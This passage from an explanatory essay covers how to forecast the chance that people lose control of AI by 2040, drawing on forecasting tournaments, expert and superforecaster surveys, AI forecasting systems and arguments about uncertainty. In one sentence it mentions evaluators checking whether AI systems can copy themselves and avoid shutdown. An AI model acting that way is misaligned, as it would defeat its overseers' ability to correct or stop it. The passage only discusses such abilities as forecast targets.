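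Even if the early part of *AI 2027* came true in every detail, that would not confirm its ending. Suppose the early part had a 30% chance of coming true, and the ending had a 20% chance if it did. The whole story then starts with a 6% chance (0.3 × 0.2). If the early part comes true, the chance of the whole story rises to 20%, but that is the same chance the ending already had if the early part came true. The scenario also has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both from roughly the same premises, so events before the split can't favour either. Early successes are evidence that the writers are good at forecasting AI progress over a year or two, which deserves some weight, but the endings depend on how superhuman AI systems and governments will behave.

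### Expecting to change one's mind

A forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. The usual name for this rule is conservation of expected evidence:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

In the 2040 example, the early benchmark results had a probability of 0.41 and raised the chance of losing control from 20% to 29%. Their absence would have lowered it to 14%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by probability, is the original 20% (0.41 × 29% + 0.59 × 14% ≈ 20%), so a person who would raise the estimate after one result must be willing to lower it after the other. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, recalls someone worried about AI who broke this rule by being ready to accept observations as grounds for concern, but only theoretical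 arguments as grounds for comfort.

A forecaster can predict the direction of an update without breaking the rule. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect to become certain after reading tomorrow's newspaper. The 99% chance of a rise to 100% is balanced by the 1% chance of a fall to zero.

But the rule limits how large an increase a forecaster can expect. If a probability p has a chance q of growing x-fold, that possibility alone contributes q × x × p to the average of its future values. That average is p, so q can't be more than 1/x. A person who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. One reader of Carlsmith's essay used the same reasoning to show that ten swings from 20% to 30% and back should have a probability of less than 0.5%.

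Carlsmith thinks many people break this limit without noticing, because they know in the abstract that AI will improve but react only when they see it. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that the next major model will be frighteningly capable, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% because the danger feels remote, they can expect to become more worried later and should be more worried now.

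He made this mistake himself. He gave the first of his six steps a 65% chance, so his 5% estimate implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if he learned that people could build dangerous systems. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study may have done something similar. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven in a follow-up survey raised their estimates about fourfold, and the other five didn't change theirs. Each of the two should have given such an increase at most about a 25% chance. Seven people following the same news are too few to prove a mistake, but if their original estimates were sound, the increases should on average have come with decreases elsewhere.

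Some people should expect to become a little more worried even though they think the danger will probably pass. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat has an 80% chance of approaching a waterfall and a tenth of such waterfalls are deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile ahead. If no sign appears, which the passengers knew was the most likely outcome, the risk rises to 10%. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely and disaster unlikely is in the same position. But a passenger whose estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears has either noticed something new or misjudged the risk earlier.

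Feelings may overshoot, however. A person with a fear of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but this is no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this example but still tends to trust his future self about AI, because that person will have seen far more. He applies the same rule if his future self turns out to be calmer. But information he hasn't seen yet can't justify an increase he already expects, because nobody can know in advance which way it will point. If a forecaster expects their estimate to rise, either the present estimate leaves out something they already know or the expected increase comes from fear.

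The starting probabilities for 2040 show how much the estimate depends on whether a forecaster's alarm is insight or only dread. They are 45% for rapid change, including 20% for a loss of control. A forecaster who learned for certain that rapid change was coming should therefore put the chance of losing control at 20/45, or 44%. Suppose the forecaster honestly imagines that day and expects to say 70%. If there is a reason for the higher figure, such as the lack of any tested way to control AI systems that outthink people, it already applies today, and the present estimate should be 0.45 × 70%, or about 32%. If there is only dread, the estimate should stay at 20%. Airline passengers can check their fear against crash statistics, but no such record exists for AI. A forecaster who can't tell insight from dread, and considers them equally likely, should use a figure halfway between 44% and 70%,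 which makes today's estimate about 26%.

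## Deciding how far to trust superforecasters and AI experts

If a forecaster puts the chance of losing control of AI by 2040 at 26%, some thoughtful people will find that absurdly high and others will find it too low. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that had a base rate and an answer within a year. Domain experts understand AI better but have no comparable forecasting record. Researchers have compared the two groups' forecasts about AI since 2022, and some of the questions now have answers.

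### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They forecast individually, refined their forecasts in teams and explained their reasoning in writing, with prizes for good explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two figures are probably reversed. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

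Forecasters can't be rewarded in 2100 for having been right about extinction, so for questions about dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Under this method, forecasters also predict what the superforecasters and the experts will answer, and those who come closest score best. People who do well at this tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are also accurate on questions that span decades.

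The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause each:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
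| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. The groups were much closer on questions where they had past cases to count. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives two examples. On a question about natural epidemics, the experts said 8% and the superforecasters said 4%. On how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, both groups mostly extended the past record.

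Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think people more likely sought evidence for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they were unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits that explanation. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

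The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, because only five AI experts were in that group. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

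After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% in the tournament, and the experts' was 6%, compared with 2%. The later question covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison is rough. Still, the experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament and six times when both groups assumed such AI would exist, so most of their disagreement was about what happens once it exists.

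### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people picked because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 were domain experts worried about AI. The worried experts had been recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024.

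At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median worried participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

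Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement. Both sides also agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They differed over what would follow and how soon. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

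The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being in that time. The sceptics were far from confident that AI was safe, but they expected its worst effects to take centuries, and that difference in timing matters a great deal for a question about 2040.

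Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the two sides' starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The two sides had chosen different reference classes, and neither could show that the other's was wrong. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous.

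The best question the participants found for settling their disagreement by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The answer would have ended the dispute if both sides had put the risk at 25% if AI systems had these abilities by 2030 and near zero if they did not, and had disagreed only about which was more likely. Nobody found a question like that, so most of the disagreement must concern later events, or assumptions that a few years of news won't test.

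The worried group's 20% is not a typical expert's view, because the organisers had chosen people with high estimates.

### The first answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

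Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

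On AI, both groups were too slow, and superforecasters were slower. The institute checked how much probability each had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
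| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster can use these figures as evidence about the groups, just as an observation can be evidence about scenarios. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, so counting them as a single observation is fairer. Using the averages, the evidence then favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

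Results on climate technology favour the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI, where progress was fast. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among experts to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

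### How the groups moved by 2026

The LEAP survey has since followed both groups. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, respondents predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months.

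On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years before the experts'. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of progress. Both groups expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had already passed three hours.

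Agreeing on the size of AI's effect does not mean agreeing on its danger. The next round of the survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI catastrophe of the size used in XPT. The median expert gave these chances:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

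Worried and relaxed forecasters agreed that fast AI progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a catastrophe.

Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the 2026 survey gave a lower figure than the 12% by 2100 that AI experts in XPT had given without assuming any particular speed. LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies, while XPT's were a small group who worked mostly among specialists in global risks. LEAP's experts had also seen four more years of news, but a good part of the difference probably comes from whom the organisers invited. The usual order was reversed for less extreme harm, with superforecasters giving a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

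In Todd's October 2026 scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July.

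AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everybody. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, but he reports his own misses as openly as other people's. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

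### What economists disagree about

AI has had only a modest effect on the economy so far, which raises the question of whether forecasters should spend less time on what AI systems will be able to do and more on what effects those abilities would have. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI's abilities by 2030 and asked respondents about the economy in each case.

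In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. The median economist still expected the American economy to grow by only 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% around 2050, compared with 2.4% recently. Superforecasters expected 3.7% and 4.0%, and the AI specialists 3.7% and 5.3%. The economists explained that new technologies take decades to spread, and pointed to ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

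Karger and colleagues then divided the spread in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

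The survey's raw answers show why the last figure is so small. The lower and upper quartiles for economists' estimates of the chance of rapid progress were 6.7% and 20%. But the median growth forecast was only 0.7 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under moderate progress, so moving 13 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress raises expected growth by about 0.1 points. When the economists all assumed rapid progress, the quartiles of their growth forecasts were 2.9% and 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points.

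The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that people disagree about AI and hardly at all about economics. Both findings could be right for the people they describe. Disagreement about AI's abilities matters little in this survey because nearly all the economists think even very capable AI would change growth only modestly. If half of them had expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the probability of that scenario would have mattered a great deal. Some people at AI companies also imagine systems well beyond the rapid scenario, and two economists who both predict "rapid progress" may mean different systems. Karger and colleagues think such misunderstandings were limited, judging by the written explanations. They also concede that the survey prominently displayed past growth figures, which may have lowered the forecasts. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed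 the survey.

On the 2040 question, two people can agree on everything AI systems will be able to do and still choose different answers, one predicting gradual spread and the other rapid change. A forecaster's record of predicting test scores is little help in choosing between those answers.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Forecasters made part of the error because they trusted the past. Assuming no change works well on most questions, as the first results from XPT showed, but it fails badly when a quantity is growing exponentially. Forecasters who did follow a trend could still follow the wrong one, as Todd did when he hedged between the old trend and the faster new one. He also didn't realize at first that, on the usual curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. It was reasonable to rely on a record, but hard to choose which one to extend.

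It is harder to tell whether forecasters gave some outcomes lower odds because they sounded strange. Superforecasters gave the MMLU result only a 7.2% chance, though a higher mark in a multiple-choice exam is not a strange idea. Strangeness may have lowered their estimates of extinction. But in 2023 the sceptics gave a 90% chance to AI that outthinks people in nearly every field, so they were not dismissing everything that sounded like science fiction.

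Many superforecasters also didn't know the field well. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in XPT whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, recalled that many others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. One thought it was a deep mystery how an AI system could understand cause and effect, until McCluskey pointed him to existing work on it. McCluskey also didn't notice any experts who knew much about machine learning.

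People who followed AI closely were better at predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, most of whom heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, they predicted 60%, and the result was 72.6%. They were predicting only a year ahead, which is easier than the two or three years in XPT. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who thought it would take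 longer.

But knowledge of the field can't be the whole explanation. The researchers who forecast a major mathematical result for 2054 had published at the best conferences, and 80 hours of study and debate barely changed the sceptics' estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

Selection probably matters more for questions about catastrophe than for questions about test scores. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to make a career of studying the danger, so a panel of AI risk specialists will contain many people who were worried before they became specialists. That would also explain why the most worried participants in XPT overestimated other people's worry, since they may mostly talk to people who share it. Superforecasters are also selected, for their accuracy on questions that resolve within months.

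Forecasters may have been unlucky in 2022. If the four AI outcomes were bound to either all happen or all not happen, someone who reasoned well and gave each a 10% chance would still be badly wrong on all four one time in ten. Bad luck is a weaker explanation for recent years, because forecasters knew about the faster trend and still underestimated progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think the run of misses needs a special explanation. They could be right if all the misses come from one unexpectedly long burst of progress, but each further year of the same error makes that harder to believe.

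### From capability to catastrophe

Someone who misjudges what AI systems can do may still be right about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve and their views of each long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean clearly towards higher or lower estimates of risk.

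The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on two things:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe given very capable AI)

Underestimating how fast AI test scores would rise mainly casts doubt on a forecaster's view of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The survey after XPT shows that correcting that view would change risk estimates little. If superforecasters became certain that AGI would exist by 2070, their estimate of the risk from AI would rise from 0.225% to about 1%, while equally certain experts would put it at 6%.

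Faster progress may raise the second part as well. The median LEAP expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Using these figures and ignoring the scenario in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk at 4%. If that person then learns that progress is faster than expected and raises the 25% to 60%, their risk estimate becomes 6.8%. That is an increase of 2.8 percentage points, far too little to close a gap like the one between 0.12% and 20%.

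People worried about AI can reasonably reply that a person who distrusts arguments with many steps, and waits for a demonstration, would have underestimated AI's progress and might be underestimating its dangers for the same reason. The absence of a correlation in XPT is only weak evidence against this, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and those that did tended to turn out the same way. But the experts who expected too much of climate technology may habitually overestimate change, which would make them too worried about AI. The scores so far justify trusting the superforecasters' very low figures somewhat less, but they don't show that the experts' figures are right. Further scoring may not help much, because there is a serious argument that nobody can measure skill at predicting rare events.

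### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and could in principle offer a third opinion alongside those of superforecasters and AI experts. An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's ongoing forecasting test. Some of the test's questions ask how published data will change, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the median superforecaster on the market and website questions. Superforecasters had again expected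 AI to improve more slowly than it did. In February, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median date for AI to beat them on this test was 2028, which was still earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033.

Critics think the announcement claimed too much. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls relying on this estimate a fundamental flaw, and says that AI systems have not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though the sample is small. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that the systems see the current market price before they answer. Of the entrants with enough market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than that price by August and none had clearly beaten it,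 so a system could do well by copying it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites four quarterly contests up to mid-2025 in which professional forecasters beat the bots; the margin was statistically significant in three. By November 2026, however, Alexander was reporting that AI systems equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions, including in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Much of the 2040 question is conditional, because a forecaster needs to estimate how likely people are to lose control if change is rapid. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

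Causal questions are even harder. If elections and recessions tend to coincide, a forecast of the economy if a party wins may reflect the recession that helped it win. An AI system could try to separate the party's effect from the recession's by forecasting every combination of the relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. To test this approach, the institute is using a computer strategy game called Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, which they can't do in the real world.

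AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. One of their advantages is that they can quickly look up large amounts of data and work out base rates, which helps least where no base rate exists. Nobody has yet shown that they keep their skill on questions like the one about 2040. Their agreement with superforecasters should not count as independent evidence, because they were trained on human writing and their inputs often include human forecasts.

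Human specialists have a similar problem applying their skill in one subject to another. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's abilities well did so largely by taking trend lines seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. But AI's future now depends more on politics, geopolitics and culture, where the same people have a poorer record. In his 2021 essay, for example, Kokotajlo expected the internet to split into separate ideological worlds, including a Christian one. No trend line shows whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. Superforecasters earned their record on politics and international affairs, so they may be more useful on the questions where AI specialists are weakest.

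### Weighting the groups by question

Instead of deciding which group to trust in general, a forecaster can divide a question into parts and give each group a weight for each part:

| Part of the question | Evidence about who does well | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems can do in the next few years | Experts gave higher probabilities to what happened, and simple trends beat most individuals | About 70% on AI experts, after checking both groups against the trend |
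| What governments and voters do in the next year or two | Superforecasters have a long record on similar questions | Mostly superforecasters, with AI forecasters as a check |
| What capable AI does to the economy | Nobody has a record, and economists disagree among themselves | Equal weights for economists, AI experts and superforecasters |
| Whether people keep control | Nobody has a record | Equal weights, with each group's own figure reported alongside |

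The 70% comes from the XPT results. Suppose a forecaster starts by trusting both groups equally and counts the four AI outcomes as one observation. Experts gave that observation 24.6% and superforecasters gave it 9.7%, so the weight on the experts becomes 24.6 ÷ (24.6 + 9.7), or 72%. Someone who treated the outcomes as independent would put more than 98% of the weight on the experts and almost ignore the superforecasters. The weight matters less now that superforecasters have moved close to the experts on AI's abilities.

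The forecaster should use the estimates people reached independently. If forecasters shift towards each other's estimates before someone averages them, a few early opinions can look like a broad consensus. In 2023 Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, saw the XPT results and moved to between 20% and 25%. He also considered acting on the experts' view while reporting his own, so that nobody would count the same opinions twice.

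Here is how the weights might work for a loss of control by 2040, with invented estimates. To keep the example short, it gives economists no separate weight:

| Part, assuming the earlier ones | AI experts | Superforecasters | Weight on experts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most mental work well before 2040 | 60% | 40% | 70% | 54% |
| This changes the world rapidly by 2040 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
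| People lose control | 30% | 3% | 50% | 16.5% |

Multiplying the combined figures gives a 4% chance. The experts' estimates alone would give 10.8%, and the superforecasters' alone about 0.4%. Raising the weight in the first row from 50% to 90% changes the result only from 3.7% to 4.3%, while raising the weight in the last row from 25% to 75% changes it from 2.4% to 5.6%.

The method of averaging also matters most in the last row. The ordinary average of 30% and 3% is 16.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 10%, which would lower the final answer from 4% to 2.5%. Test scores and tournament results can help set the weight in the first row. For the last row, the forecaster has to examine each group's reasons for expecting people to keep or lose control, because neither group has a record on that question.

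## Deciding whether to state a probability at all

A forecaster who combines the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters can arrive at a 4% chance that people lose control of AI by 2040. Some economists would advise the forecaster to say "I don't know" instead, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to disregard such figures for human extinction.

### Uncertainty without numbers

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for situations where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. Insurers face risk in this sense. He used "uncertainty", now called Knightian uncertainty by economists, for situations too unusual for anyone to form such a group.

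Knight wrote that people deciding about a single case act the same whether or not they can measure the uncertainty. They treat their own opinion as if it were a success rate from repeated trials. He did not conclude that they should do without probabilities. He also thought one could group a person's judgements, since some people judge better than others and chance errors partly cancel out. Forecasting tournaments similarly group judgements by scoring each person over hundreds of questions.

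Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention as examples of uncertainty. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability in such cases: "We simply do not know." But he added that people have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated one. In practice they assume that the present will continue, or they copy the majority, and these habits can collapse without warning. A forecaster who declines to give a number for AI in 2040 may fall back on the same habits, and so treat "things go on as before" as the default without arguing for it.

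Keynes's colleague Frank Ramsey defended numerical probabilities with an argument about betting. Suppose someone will pay $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if AI stalls by 2040, and $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $120 and return $100 in total, so the buyer loses $20 whatever happens. People can avoid certain losses like this if the prices they accept follow the rules of probability. By the 1960s the economist Milton Friedman was rejecting Knight's distinction altogether.

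Kay and King's *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) revived the idea of uncertainty that nobody can remove by looking something up or describe with a known set of probabilities, as one can with a roulette wheel. They call this uncertainty radical. Often people don't even know what kinds of things might happen. In an article also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay answers Ramsey that sensible people refuse most bets, not least because whoever offers one probably knows more than they do. He adds that running a computer simulation on many different guesses does not turn them into probabilities.

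Kay uses Covid as an example. The book warned readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Perhaps nobody needed that figure, but a health ministry deciding how many masks to store needs to know whether pandemics come roughly once in ten years or once in a thousand. A government also can't avoid having a policy on AI the way someone can turn down a bet, because doing nothing is itself a policy.

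Kay and King also cite the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Radical Uncertainty*, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was there at between 30% and 95%, and Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". In UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), a critic of their book would keep the numbers but put wide error bars around them and leave room for surprises. That seems the better lesson, because Obama could see from the spread that his advisers disagreed and that none of them thought the chance was as low as 1%.

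### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower argument in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They accept that people can give probabilities for one-off events, and they don't mind researchers forecasting extinction, but they object to governments acting on the results. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to those who disagree, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly because of a 10% chance of extinction, the companies can fairly ask where the 10% came from.

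A forecaster can get a probability from past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past case is similar enough to count. Sherlock Holmes once uses a theory to put the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds, having deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids, but nobody has a theory of AI and its regulation that is nearly as reliable. Personal judgements about extinction differed more than a hundredfold in XPT, and when Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer in conversation. They expect future estimates to move closer together even without new evidence, because forecasters rewarded for predicting one another's answers can start from the published medians.

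Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record may not make someone's judgement worth trusting, because skill on one kind of question may not transfer to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster overstates very small risks.

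### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Their thought experiment has two forecasters. F always knows the true probability of an event and states it. G knows it too but never states a probability below 1%, so G says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts must each make before F has a 95% chance of getting the better average score?

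Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability, p, is below 1%. On one of those, F's expected lead is

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which the two agree, the lead is only about 0.000025 per forecast. Luck moves scores far more than that. The number of forecasts needed is roughly

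N = (1.645 × s ÷ lead)²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores on one pair of forecasts, and 1.645 comes from the 95% requirement. If F and G answer different questions, s is about 0.71 and N is about two billion. Narayanan and Kapoor give a hundred million, because they worked out only how N grows as G's minimum shrinks and left out the constants. The same recalculation for the Brier score, the squared error that IARPA used, roughly confirms their figure:

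| Score | Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor | Different questions, recalculated | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much lower because when both forecasters answer the same questions, a surprising event hurts both their scores, so most of the luck cancels out. Even so, no tournament asks 100,000 questions.

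An organiser could do better by asking only about rare events, because only about 1,100 of the 110,000 shared questions have a true probability below 1%, and the rest provide no information. Gross exaggeration would take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, the chance that none happens is only 5% if the 1% is right. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of error undetectable, although telling 1 in 10,000 from one in a million this way would take about 30,000 questions.

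Their point about the aliens still holds. The rare events in such a test would be things like bank failures and earthquakes, which have historical records, so a person who judged them perfectly might still misjudge AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who overstates a tiny risk is barely penalized, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of their range. But the best strategy under this score is to report the average. Someone who finds 2% and one in a million equally believable should say about 1%, which fairly reflects their doubt even though it may look exaggerated to a person convinced of the lower figure.

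### Refusing a number still leaves a choice

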